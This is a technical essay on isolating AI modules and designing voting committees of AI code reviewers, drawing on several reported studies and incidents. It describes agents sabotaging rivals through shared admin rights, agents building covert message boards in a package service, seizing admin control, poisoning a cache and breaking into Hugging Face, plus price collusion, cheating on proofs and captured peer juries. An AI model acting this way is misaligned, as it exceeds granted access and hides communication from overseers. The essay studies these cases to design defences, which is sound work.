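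**Virtual machines** divide one computer into several that each run their own operating system. In the strictest form, the hypervisor (the software that divides the computer) assigns processor cores, memory and devices at start-up and never moves them. *Jiao* (2026), a paper on robots that run motor control beside less critical software, found that isolation made the timing of a control loop much steadier. However, *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026) points out that virtual machines on one chip still share caches and the connections to memory, so the load in one can affect the timing of another. A virtual machine also doesn't restrict which services the software inside it can reach over the network.

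These mechanisms all aim at what the car industry calls **freedom from interference**. The functional-safety standard ISO 26262 defines this as the absence of "cascading failures" between elements that could violate a safety requirement, according to the definition Haworth (2017) quotes in *A question about ISO26262*. A cascading failure occurs when one element's failure makes another fail. The standard covers interference in timing and execution, in memory, and in the exchange of information, according to TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021). In practice, engineers guard against these with, respectively, a watchdog that enforces each task's order and running time, a memory protection unit, and end-to-end protection of messages. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes these measures and the incentive for using them, which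 is that without them all the software on a control unit has to meet the strictest safety level that any part of it needs.

Freedom from interference applies in one direction at a time. A builder may show that the entertainment system cannot disturb the brakes without showing that the brakes cannot disturb the entertainment system. Modules that vote as peers need freedom from interference in both directions between every pair. The definition also leaves out failures with a common cause, which exida's *iso 26262 independence and related terms* treats as a separate category.

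### Logins and shared machines

An AI agent can do a great deal of damage without breaking through any of these barriers, by using rights it has been given. In an Anthropic experiment, three copies of the same model each had their own virtual machine. Each copy had to translate a program on a fourth machine from Python into another language, and each had a different target language. None of the agents knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours, and repeated this 120 times for each model they tested.

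With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and deployed malicious code disguised as another agent's. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of those the truce came only after one agent had won by force. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in.

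The private machines did not protect the agents, because the program they were all changing was on the shared machine, where their administrator rights let them sabotage one another without hacking anything. Behaviour that Anthropic had seen in real use inspired the test, but the researchers built the conflict into the instructions, so the results do not show how often agents sabotage one another in ordinary work. The experiment also had no comparison group in which each agent worked on its own copy of the program. Separate copies would have removed the means of sabotage and let a person choose between three finished versions.

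The truces are encouraging, but they depended on the agents' choices. Anthropic found that its most capable models often locked the others out before making peace, and warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. A ten-minute lockout is long enough to decide a vote. A reviewer only needs to read one change, run tests in its own workspace and send one vote. Its login should allow nothing else, so that it can't lock other agents out.

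### How agents at OpenAI turned a package service into a message board

A shared service can connect modules even when each has its own sealed environment. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident. The agents ran in separate sandboxes (closed computing environments), and OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet during these tests. They still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from an internal service called Artifactory and gave many of them the same login.

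According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent first wrote a file to the service on 20 April. On 12 May, an agent that could not find a file it needed for a training task left a note there asking others to upload it. Other agents began to find such notes the next day and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The agents built it using the shared login, without exploiting a security flaw.

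In late June, agents took administrator control of the service. Staff who looked into an alert on 27 June saw that agents were using it to pass messages, but advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents knocked the service out. OpenAI rebuilt it, withdrew the shared login from new work, blocked the weak points the agents had used, and had it running again on 6 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

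On 8 July, less than three days after the rebuilt service came online, agents had a new message board. This time they wrote messages in folder names instead of in files. They developed rules for sorting messages, addressing one another and settling conflicts, and used the board to share tools, techniques and logins. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, where they expected to find answers to their test. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and the next day disabled 311 storage areas that had carried messages.

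The repair on 6 July failed because it closed particular routes but left the agents with a shared service in which they could still create things. After the break-in, OpenAI blocked the service and then removed it from that environment, which was the right first step under the procedure above. If the agents needed packages, a separate read-only copy for each agent would have let them install software without giving them anywhere to write.

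The service also gave the agents a way to reach one another's work directly. One agent put its own content into the service's cache under the name of a trusted system image, so a later request for that image could have fetched the substitute. OpenAI found no evidence that any other agent ran it. A review committee is exposed in the same way if all five reviewers install their testing tools from one cache that any of them can alter.

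In a separate test on 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the cache anyone could read, and used it to regain administrator access. The earlier agents did not have to be running or intend to help. This is the same problem as Rushby's uncleared scratch memory, except that here the later agents used what they found.

Most of the agents' requests for help concerned tasks they could not do. The set had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's internal tests. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer OpenAI let them work. A committee could reduce the pressure to ask for help by letting a reviewer answer "cannot judge", for instance when the tests it needs will not run, and then sending the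 change to a person.

These agents were not voting, and the conditions were unusual. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, so it had switched off safeguards that its customers' products have. The model behind most of the activity was a research prototype trained to be persistent. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its coding product cut the tendency to attack infrastructure to less than 1% of its earlier level. Ordinary reviewers are therefore much less likely to look for a way out. But the first message board required only a shared login and a missing file, both of which are common in software companies.

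OpenAI has since put high-risk agents in virtual machines, with one layer of network controls at the sandbox and a second, independent layer around the wider cluster. The second layer helps only if a fault in the first cannot disable it, so agents must not be able to change either. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach.

### Channels that nobody designed

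OpenAI's message board was an unintended channel, a path for information between modules that the designers did not provide. Such a channel exists wherever one module can change something and another can detect the change, even if the change doesn't look like a message. Folder names were enough at OpenAI, but the number of files in a folder or the time a file was last changed would also work.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that copies of Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories and had used accounts that other agents created. Will Anderson describes the case in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation.

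Modules can also influence one another through information they can all see, even when none of them means to send a message. In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents sold the same goods, and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private line between them, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct line, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, because they could all see the public price list. Similarly, if the review committee can see a running tally with three approvals, reviewers that have not finished may follow. The voter should keep votes hidden until the deadline.

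Computer security offers subtler examples. Rushby describes two programs that share disk space. One fills the disk or leaves room on it, the other tries to create a file, and each success or failure carries one bit. A program can also signal by giving up the processor early or late. Fixed allocations remove the disk channel, because no program can then use up another's space. For timing channels, security engineers usually add noise or blur the clocks until less than about ten bits a second get through. That may protect a long document, but a vote is a single bit, so at ten bits a second one reviewer could easily tell the others how to vote.

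Noise also makes a system less predictable, so Rushby rejects it for aircraft, where a fixed schedule that leaves nothing to signal with is better. The committee can come close to that by giving each reviewer its own machine and a fixed period to work in. A builder with limited time should still deal with shared files and services first, because any sound reviewer that can read English can pick up a note in a shared folder. Signalling through a processor's timing requires two modules that both know the signalling code, so it matters mainly if an attacker controls both or if the modules have learned to collude.

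### Text that enters another model's context

A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text in its context. If a faulty model's output goes into another model's context, the second model may therefore treat it as instructions. The output can include an instruction to repeat it. A model that follows this instruction copies the text into its own output, and the next model to read that output may do the same. Lee and Tiwari studied such self-copying prompts in 2024, and Anderson cites their work as an early study of how bad behaviour can spread between agents.

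Later results on the size of the danger are mixed. Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how misaligned ideas and behaviours spread between agents and found the risks easy to mitigate at present. Anderson suggests that this finding may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate realistic spread, since researchers have to guess which ideas would catch on among real agents.

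The OpenAI incident gives some evidence in the other direction. In the records of their reasoning, some agents decided to continue the attack because their peers were taking part. Anderson cautions that an agent would probably not have found the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The messages may have given agents an excuse for what they were inclined to do anyway. Neither the study nor the incident shows how easily a message could lead a sound reviewer to misbehave.

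The committee can avoid most of this risk because its members do not need to read one another's output. A channel limited to "approve" or "refuse" cannot carry an instruction, including one that copies itself. The voter has to enforce that limit by rejecting any other value, since a faulty reviewer may send one.

Reviewers also write reasons for their votes, which people need in order to fix a refused change. These reasons should go where people can read them and reviewers cannot. Many code-hosting services show comments beside the change, so an agent that fetches the change may fetch the comments as well. A developer who pastes a reviewer's comment into the description of the next version also puts that reviewer's text into the context of all five. The company can reduce both risks by giving the reviewers only the changed files and a description in a fixed format.

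Some agents have long-term memory, where they keep notes between tasks. If reviewers shared a store of "lessons from earlier reviews", one compromised reviewer could influence the others for months. Keeping each reviewer's notes private confines the damage to one vote, but a bad instruction can still persist in them, so someone should be able to inspect and erase each reviewer's notes separately. Designers who let reviewers discuss a change before voting are deliberately reopening a path between them, with the added risk that a faulty reviewer persuades the others.

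### Training data from a peer

Modules can affect one another through training even if they never run at the same time. Companies often improve a model by training it further on selected examples (fine-tuning), and another model's output is a cheap source of examples. Removing the bad examples first may not stop one model's traits from passing to the other. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who told one model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on those numbers. The numbers never mentioned cats, yet the second model sometimes took on the obsession, even when nobody had asked about its favourite animal.

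Cloud and colleagues found this effect, which they call subliminal learning, reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found it in a model from Google's Gemma family. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights. If that is right, the choice of training method could reduce the risk. But the paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning method, so the explanation may not apply to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

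Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied a related route, in which subliminal associations carry a behaviour from one agent to another. Anderson expects this to be much harder to filter or monitor than the spread of openly misaligned ideas. A filter can detect an instruction to approve bad code, but a list of numbers contains no such instruction to detect. It is therefore safer to record where training data came from and to keep a reviewer's output out of its peers' training.

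A company could break this rule without noticing by fine-tuning all five reviewers every month on the committee's past decisions. A compromised reviewer would have helped make those decisions, so its influence would reach the other four even if nobody trained on its written reviews. Training on outcomes that the reviewers did not produce would be better, such as whether people later had to reverse the change or found a security hole in it. A company that wants to learn from one reviewer's work could have people check and rewrite the examples, although this costs more and takes longer.

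Training can also lead agents to rebuild a channel after the company has closed it. The agents that rebuilt OpenAI's message board ran on a model that had been in training while the first board was in use. OpenAI reviewed the records and found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels during training and that the training had reinforced this. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of teaching its models to work with other agents through an official tool. In one of the training runs behind that model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Wiping the service removed the messages but not the model's habit. After a compromise, a company therefore has to clear the faulty reviewer's files and trace which models trained on its output.

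## Deciding whether modules may talk before they vote

In a sealed vote, each module judges the case alone and receives no other module's vote until all are in. This limits a faulty module's influence to its own vote. If the modules discuss the case first, they can pool information, but a faulty module can also change how the others vote.

Either choice can lead the review committee to make serious mistakes. Suppose a change contains a subtle login flaw that each of the five reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing, independently of the others. Under sealed voting with a three-approval rule, at least three reviewers must notice the flaw to stop the change, which happens 16% of the time. At least one reviewer notices it 83% of the time. If that reviewer could show the others the faulty line and always convince them, the committee would stop about five times as many of these flaws.

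Suppose an attacker controls one reviewer, which always approves, and each of the other four wrongly approves 10% of bad changes. With sealed votes, about 5% of bad changes get through. If the attacker's reviewer can also persuade each of the others to abandon a correct refusal 20% of the time, about 31% get through.

### Debate among sound modules

In multi-agent debate, the usual form of discussion, several models answer a question separately, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. After a few rounds, a vote or a judge decides the final answer. Debate often beats a single model, but so does a vote among several models without discussion, so a fair test has to compare debate with voting alone.

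Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made that comparison with five copies of a small model on seven question sets, from arithmetic to medicine. They tried three forms of debate, each with two, three and five rounds.

| Model | One copy alone | Best form of debate | Plain majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, voting's lead came entirely from the arithmetic questions, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six sets combined, the two were level. For Llama, voting stayed about two points ahead even without arithmetic. These models are old and small, but in a 2026 experiment discussed below, Becker and colleagues also found no clear difference between debate and voting in 16 of 18 comparisons where no agent was faulty.

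Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of belief. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total. After each round, the agent adds one to the matching count for every answer it saw. Suppose five agents each start with a count of six for the right answer and four for a wrong one. Each is then right with probability 0.6, so an agent that sees all five answers, including its own, adds on average three to the right answer's count and two to the wrong one's. The right answer's expected share is then 9 out of 15, which is still 0.6.

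Debate behaves like a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its present value. A single debate may move the agents towards the truth or away from it, but on average they end where they began. A plain vote does benefit from having more agents. If these five err independently, their majority is right 68% of the time.

The model counts a peer's answer but leaves out the argument for it, and hearing arguments is the main reason for wanting a discussion. A reviewer that points to a faulty line gives its colleagues something to check. The result also requires that an agent's peers, on average, believe what it already believes. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this result with a theorem by Hu and colleagues (2025), who assume that agents learn about an underlying concept from one another's answers and prove that debate can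 then beat a majority vote under certain conditions. The two theories differ in what they assume an agent learns from its peers, and what it does learn depends on the task.

Choi and colleagues also tested a debate in which they locked in each agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds, Qwen's average was 83% instead of 71%, well above the plain vote, but no real system knows which answers are correct. When they instead had agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority, the average reached about 76% at best, slightly below the vote. Debate therefore helps most when something other than the agents' opinions can identify a right answer.

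Sharing can also help modules search. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security holes in 15 open-source projects while sharing a forum and reviewing one another's findings. Agents that worked alone on assigned parts of the code found 21 holes. The group found 266 with about four times the computation, and only 12 holes were found by both methods. Roughly half of the group's findings lay outside the code assigned to the lone agents, and within that code the two methods were about equally efficient. A separate arbiter decided which findings were genuine, so the agents could help one another search without controlling that decision.

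### One faulty voice in a discussion

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a plain vote in groups of three agents. Some agents had read a false passage about the question, but none was trying to deceive. Each comparison matched the number of misinformed agents in the debate and the vote. The study used three open models and asked common-sense, factual and moral questions.

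With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than voting. On the moral questions it was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 percentage points. With two or three misinformed agents, debate usually did better, by up to 24 points, because a plain vote tends to follow the misinformed majority. A designer who has chosen enough modules to outvote f faults is planning for a sound majority, and in that case debate brought no significant benefit.

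The misinformed agent was no more persuasive than any other dissenter. It made the group's answers worse by disagreeing more often and by sometimes speaking last. When the agent spoke last, the group adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases, compared with at most 17% when it spoke first. Under one of the two decision rules, the last speaker's answer automatically became the group's. Becker and colleagues chose passages that reliably mislead a single agent, so ordinary errors would probably do less harm.

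In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) replaced one of three agents with an adversary that argued for a plausible wrong answer. For questions that every sound agent had answered correctly at the start, they counted how often at least one of those agents was wrong after five rounds. This figure would be zero by definition with sealed votes.

| Sound agents and test | No adversary | One adversary | One adversary, one sound agent of another model |
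|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The adversary did great damage in two cases and almost none in the third. Even without an adversary, discussion led the Llama agents to abandon correct answers on about one such question in seven. Debate also corrects some wrong answers, which this measure doesn't count. Adding a sound agent that runs a different model helped every time. Part of that improvement may come from the added agent's own answers, since they count in the last column and that agent may be harder to mislead.

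How a group reaches its decision after a discussion matters as much as the discussion. In *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three of five agents colluded on the same wrong answer. Only 3.26% of the sound agents that started with the right answer gave it up, but the group's result became wrong on 28.30% of the tasks it had previously got right. Most of the harm must therefore have come in the last step, where a single model, the orchestrator, reads the final answers and writes the group's result.

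A simple majority vote would have been worse, since three colluders out of five win every vote. But an orchestrator decides alone, so no other module can outvote it when it is faulty. It may also be biased. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a central model presented with two sides agreed more often with the side that ran on the same model as itself.

Earlier experiments on teams with assigned roles found that the harm from a faulty agent varied widely with the team's structure. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance fell by 23.7% in chains, 10.5% in teams of equals and 5.5% in hierarchies, where a senior agent can compare several versions of the same work. However, the faulty agent's role also differed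 between structures. In the chains it wrote the code, while in one of the hierarchies it was one of two debaters under a judge.

Huang and colleagues also added an inspector that corrected messages between agents, and told every agent to challenge the messages it received. Together, these measures recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the systems that needed them most. Becker and colleagues tried a verifier that listed unsupported claims just before the vote, but it never raised accuracy. One likely reason is that it ran only after the agents had stated their answers.

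### What a running count does

Modules can influence one another without exchanging arguments if each can see how the earlier ones voted. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents chose among 48 newly written songs. Each agent saw the titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, one population of 1,440 agents chose in isolation, while agents in 16 other populations of 720 could see how many recommendations every song already had. Half of these 16 populations saw the songs in random order and half by popularity.

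In every model, the counts shifted choices away from those of the isolated agents. With songs in random order, the average shift was about nine times as large as in a similar experiment with people, and with ranked songs it was four times as large. Populations that started under the same conditions ended with different winners. The choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to isolated agents did in 12 of the 13 models with random order and in all 13 with ranking.

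More capable models followed the counts less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the songs were ranked. The comparison with people is rough because the two experiments used different songs and procedures. Choosing songs is also a matter of taste, so these figures do not measure how often a visible count would cause a wrong decision about code. But the experiments show that early votes can strongly influence later ones, so an attacker who controlled one reviewer in a committee with a public tally would vote first.

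A builder also cannot rely on a group's confidence to reveal the problem. In *Conformity Dynamics*, agents that had more connections and gave less weight to their own judgement produced more wrong answers with high confidence.

### A lying source and a lone fact

Whether discussion is worth its risks depends partly on how well models judge what others tell them. Anthropic tested this from opposite sides in August 2026.

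In the first experiment, one agent, the listener, made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not see, such as which route to take. It relied on four scripted scouts. Each reported on part of that world, for instance the speed of certain routes, and their reports overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about matters that affected the decision. The researchers never told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but it could find out because a false report eventually contradicted an honest one.

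Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. One trusted every scout and averaged the reports, and the other excluded the liar as soon as its reports contradicted those of two other scouts. Newer models came closer to the second policy. As the liar lied more often, the routing accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

The second experiment used what psychologists call a hidden profile, in which each member of a group receives different facts about the options. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) traces the method to Stasser and Titus, and explains that a group can do well only by exchanging and combining its facts, not by counting its members' first preferences. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options in hiring, investment or property-buying decisions. The evidence the agents had in common favoured the wrong option,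 but individual agents held facts that should have settled the choice in favour of the right one. The agents discussed the case and then voted.

Anthropic ran 400 episodes with each model. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents reached the right majority in about 85% of episodes. Groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%, which is worse than tossing a coin. For a group to succeed, the agent with the decisive fact had to recognise its importance and speak up, and the others had to believe it despite an apparent consensus.

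Sealed votes would not have saved these groups from error, since most members would have voted on the misleading evidence they shared. More talk may not help either. *Consilience* (2026) notes that extra agents or rounds do not guarantee better reasoning, and that such groups need someone or something to draw out unshared evidence and challenge early conclusions.

Making agents more sceptical helps protect the group from the lying scout, but it also makes the group more likely to dismiss a lone member who has the decisive fact. The other three may be unable to tell these cases apart, because in both one member contradicts the rest. If they believe such a member 80% of the time, they accept 80% of both the lone truths and the lone lies. If they lower this to 30%, they reject 70% of both. Anthropic draws the same conclusion and points to human institutions that make trust depend on circumstances,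 such as courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness.

Becker and colleagues added one sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read a false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting, and when the passage was true it made no significant difference. The warning therefore seems to have done no harm, but the models could often answer these questions without the passage, so they lost little by doubting a true one. Doubt could do more harm in a hidden-profile group, which needs a fact that only one member holds.

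The scouts' reports overlapped, so the listener could check one against another. In the hidden-profile groups, the others could not look up the decisive fact. A claim about code is usually more like the scouts' reports. If one reviewer reports that line 212 accepts an empty password, the other four can look at the same file. The committee can therefore give weight to a lone claim that the others can check. A claim that they cannot check, such as a warning about a customer's private system, should go to a person.

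### Designs between silence and debate

The simplest compromise is to let modules talk but hide their votes. If there is a trusted voter, it only has to withhold the votes until the deadline. Without one, the modules can use a commit-reveal scheme:

1. Each reviewer joins its vote to a long random number and computes a hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can work out the input.
2. All reviewers publish their hashes. They are now committed, because a different vote would give a different hash.
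3. Once every hash is in, they publish their votes and random numbers, and anyone can recompute the hashes to check them.

Without the random number, a peer could hash "approve" and "refuse", the only two possible votes, and see which one matched. A reviewer can still decline to reveal its vote after seeing the others. The committee should count a missing vote as a refusal, so that a reviewer can block a change by withholding its vote but can't get one released that way.

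*Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (2026) considers commit-reveal voting for Cardano, a blockchain whose representatives now vote in public and can revise their votes. They can follow an apparent majority, wait to see the tally, or come under pressure to reverse a recorded vote. Commit-reveal would stop them from copying votes, but a persuasive liar could still mislead them when they discuss a proposal beforehand, which the scheme allows.

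*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes discussion followed by hidden votes for agents that maintain a shared store of knowledge. In a simulation of 100 agents, hiding the votes improved precision by 8.2 to 8.6 percentage points, more than any other part of the design. The agents were scripts, so the size of this benefit depends on how readily they copy one another. The simulation did not test the discussion itself.

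A fixed ballot format can carry some information with much less risk. Johnson has each voter choose a reason from a short list, such as "inaccurate" or "unsourced". In the review committee, each refusal could include a type of fault, a file and a line number. This is enough to direct the other reviewers to a suspected hole, but it leaves no room to argue at length or give instructions to another model. The component that counts the votes should reject any ballot that names a file or line the change does not contain.

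The committee could go one step further and hold a single round of evidence without opinions:

1. Each reviewer casts a sealed vote. If it refuses, it also submits the location of the fault and, where possible, a test that demonstrates it.
2. A small program runs each test in its own closed environment. It passes on the location, the type of fault and the result, but not the text of the test, which could contain instructions.
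3. Every reviewer receives the same list in random order, with no names and no vote counts.
4. The reviewers cast a second sealed vote. The change goes live only if at least three approve it in both ballots.

Requiring a change to pass both ballots keeps the benefit of discussion and removes most of its danger, because nothing a faulty reviewer submits can release a change that the first ballot stopped. In the opening example, the attacker would get at most 5% of bad changes through instead of 31%, and a reviewer that had found the login flaw could still point it out. If no reviewer submits evidence, the company can skip the second ballot.

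A faulty reviewer could still raise false alarms and lead the other reviewers to reject good changes. A person should therefore look at any change that passes the first ballot and fails the second. None of the experiments above tested this procedure. The debate in which Choi and colleagues locked in correct answers suggests what a reliable check could add, but a test written by a reviewer is a much weaker check than knowing the correct answer.

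### Coalitions and captured juries

Sealed votes do not stop modules from following a shared plan. The agents in Anthropic's pricing game kept matching prices through the public list even without private lines. Identical prices alone don't prove collusion, since these sellers had equal wholesale costs and may also have reached the same price by competing. But in the version with private lines, one agent made the intent plain by arguing in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin".

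If a committee shows its members everyone's past votes, a reviewer could learn which colleagues tend to approve a certain kind of change, and join them. People need these records to audit the committee, but the reviewers don't need them. Hiding the records from reviewers doesn't prevent copies of one model from agreeing without any contact.

In a September 2026 study of coordination, Google DeepMind had groups of 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro work together on 71 mathematical conjectures written in Lean 4, a language in which software can check proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found a way to cheat, and 27 minutes later no problems were left. A quarter of the agents began to audit others, boycott them or file complaints.

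A second DeepMind paper, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, posted on 4 December 2026, gave agents new mechanisms for punishing cheats. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* reports more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions. They again used 100 agents and 71 conjectures, but mostly with newer Gemini 4 models. Without the mechanisms, 44% to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent. With them, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender and punished no honest agent.

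These results held until about half of the agents formed a dishonest coalition. The coalition could then take over the peer juries that decided punishments and use them to remove honest agents. Independent juries and juries of designated "police" agents resisted takeover better.

A coalition that holds half the agents is especially dangerous because it can expel honest agents and become a majority. Suppose a system draws juries of five at random from 100 agents. A coalition of 20 gets a majority on about 5% of juries, and on well under 1% if the juries have 15 members. A coalition of 50 gets a majority on half of all juries, whatever their size. If it uses those juries to expel ten honest agents, it makes up 50 of the remaining 90 and controls about 60% of juries of five. Larger juries then help the coalition, because they are more likely to have the same majority as the whole group.

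An independent jury offers protection only as long as it is honest. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town whose agents belonged to three organisations, one of which also ran the central service that enforced the rules. When that organisation cheated, the service let through 71 crimes by the organisation's agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of the organisation's false reports against innocent agents. The other agents never tried to remove the culprits, although the rules allowed it. With a shared record that each organisation checked for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs.

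Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the record system they tested, though they registered their study plans in advance. Their solution also depends on rules that a program can apply mechanically. The review committee can use such a record to check which modules voted and whether the voter counted correctly, but not whether a change is safe.

The fault limits already assume that the f faulty modules cooperate as cleverly as they can, so the limits still hold if those modules plan together in secret. With sealed votes and a trusted voter, a quorum larger than f prevents the faulty modules from releasing a bad change with their own votes, and a quorum of at most N − f prevents them from blocking a good change that all the sound modules approve. The five-member committee, with its quorum of three, has both guarantees against two colluding modules.

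The rule doesn't protect against mistakes by the sound modules. Two colluders on that committee need only one more approval. If the three sound reviewers each independently approve 10% of bad changes by mistake, at least one of them will approve a given bad change 27% of the time. An attacker who can submit five different bad changes has a 79% chance of getting at least one through. The company should therefore limit how often an author can try again after a refusal.

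The fault limits also assume that sound modules remain sound until the votes are counted. If each faulty module can persuade one sound module during discussion, each fault produces two wrong votes, and surviving one fault takes five modules instead of three. A builder can estimate how many extra modules discussion requires by planting a faulty module and counting how many votes change.

Once a coalition is as large as the quorum, it can release any change. Raising the quorum from three to four stops three colluders from doing so but lets two colluders block every change. To stop a larger coalition, the company needs a safeguard that the reviewers do not vote on, such as tests that none of them can edit or a person who must approve every change to the payment code.

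## Distributing inputs and counting the votes

Lala and Harper treat agreement (every module has an identical copy of the input) and validity (that copy is correct) as separate conditions. The voter can compare votes only if the inputs agree, and the winning vote is right only if they are also valid. If someone forges a test report and all five AI reviewers read it, their inputs agree but are not valid.

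Working flight computers produce matching outputs if they agree on their inputs, but those outputs are right only if the inputs are also valid. Even agreement is easy to get wrong. Lala and Harper report that distributing inputs incorrectly caused at least one redundant computer to fail in flight.

The two conditions are hard to meet together. The simplest way to make inputs agree is to take them from one source, but then one poisoned document or blinded sensor misleads every module. Suppose attackers have poisoned one documentation source in fifty, and any reviewer that reads a poisoned source approves a bad change. If all five reviewers use the same source, the change gets through one time in fifty. If each uses a different source, and the poisonings are independent, three or more reviewers are misled only about once in 13,000 times.

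deVadoss and Artzt want both. Their general design gives every module identical inputs, yet they suggest that the modules in their self-driving car use different sensors. A builder has to decide which inputs to share.

### Where the modules get their inputs

The modules can each fetch the input and compare what they received. In the review committee, each reviewer downloads the change, computes its hash and puts the hash on its ballot. The voter rejects any ballot whose hash differs from that of the registered change, which catches a code-hosting service that shows one reviewer a harmless version. This takes almost no work for files. Sensor readings that only one module can take require more, because the modules need the full Byzantine exchange of forwarded messages. Comparing copies doesn't detect errors that were already in the source.

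Separate sources confine such an error to the modules that use the bad source, but they also make sound modules disagree more often. If a camera module reports a pedestrian and a radar module does not, one of them may be broken, or both may be working as well as their sensors allow. The system can therefore no longer treat a lone dissenting vote as a sign of a fault.

A signed evidence package instead gives every module the same evidence. One program collects the change, the test results and the company's rules, and signs the bundle. In He and Yu's scheme, each vote is tied to a particular voting round, proposed change, system state and evidence package, with hashes identifying the change and the package. A validator that finds a mismatch refuses or abstains, which prevents votes cast on different evidence from being counted together. The package takes few resources and makes votes easy to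 audit. But the collecting program becomes a single point of failure, and anything false in the package reaches every module. He and Yu stress that a matching hash doesn't show that the evidence is true, and they list shared evidence among the causes of validators erring together.

Flight engineers combine these methods. Lala and Harper describe four computers with three copies of a sensor, each connected to a different computer:

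1. The computer that reads a sensor shares the value through the Byzantine exchange, so all working computers hold the same value for that sensor.
2. They repeat this for the other two sensors, so each has the same three readings.
3. Each computer discards readings that are out of range or have changed impossibly fast, then takes the middle value or the average of the rest.

All working computers get the same value because they apply the same rule to the same readings, and that value can still be correct if one sensor is broken. The review committee could run every test three times, on three separate servers, then include all three reports in the package and have a program take the majority result for each test.

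Documents have no middle value, but a program can compare three copies of the same manual and drop one that differs. This catches tampering with a copy but not a lie in the original. The reviewers could instead consult different manuals, but then even reviewers that are working correctly would disagree more often.

The change itself has to be the same for everyone, so an instruction hidden in it still reaches all five reviewers. A program can partly remedy this by stripping the comments from the copies that two or three reviewers receive. Text hidden in a comment then reaches only the others. Comments sometimes explain why odd-looking code is correct, so the reviewers who don't see them will also refuse more good changes.

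### Exact and approximate comparison

With exact comparison, two outputs match only if every bit is the same. Lala and Harper give four conditions under which all working computers produce identical outputs:

- They start in the same state, including memory, registers and clocks.
- They receive the same inputs in the same order.
- They carry out the same operations.
- They finish within a known time of one another.

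If the conditions hold, a computer whose output differs from the majority's must be faulty, and nobody has to judge how serious the difference is.

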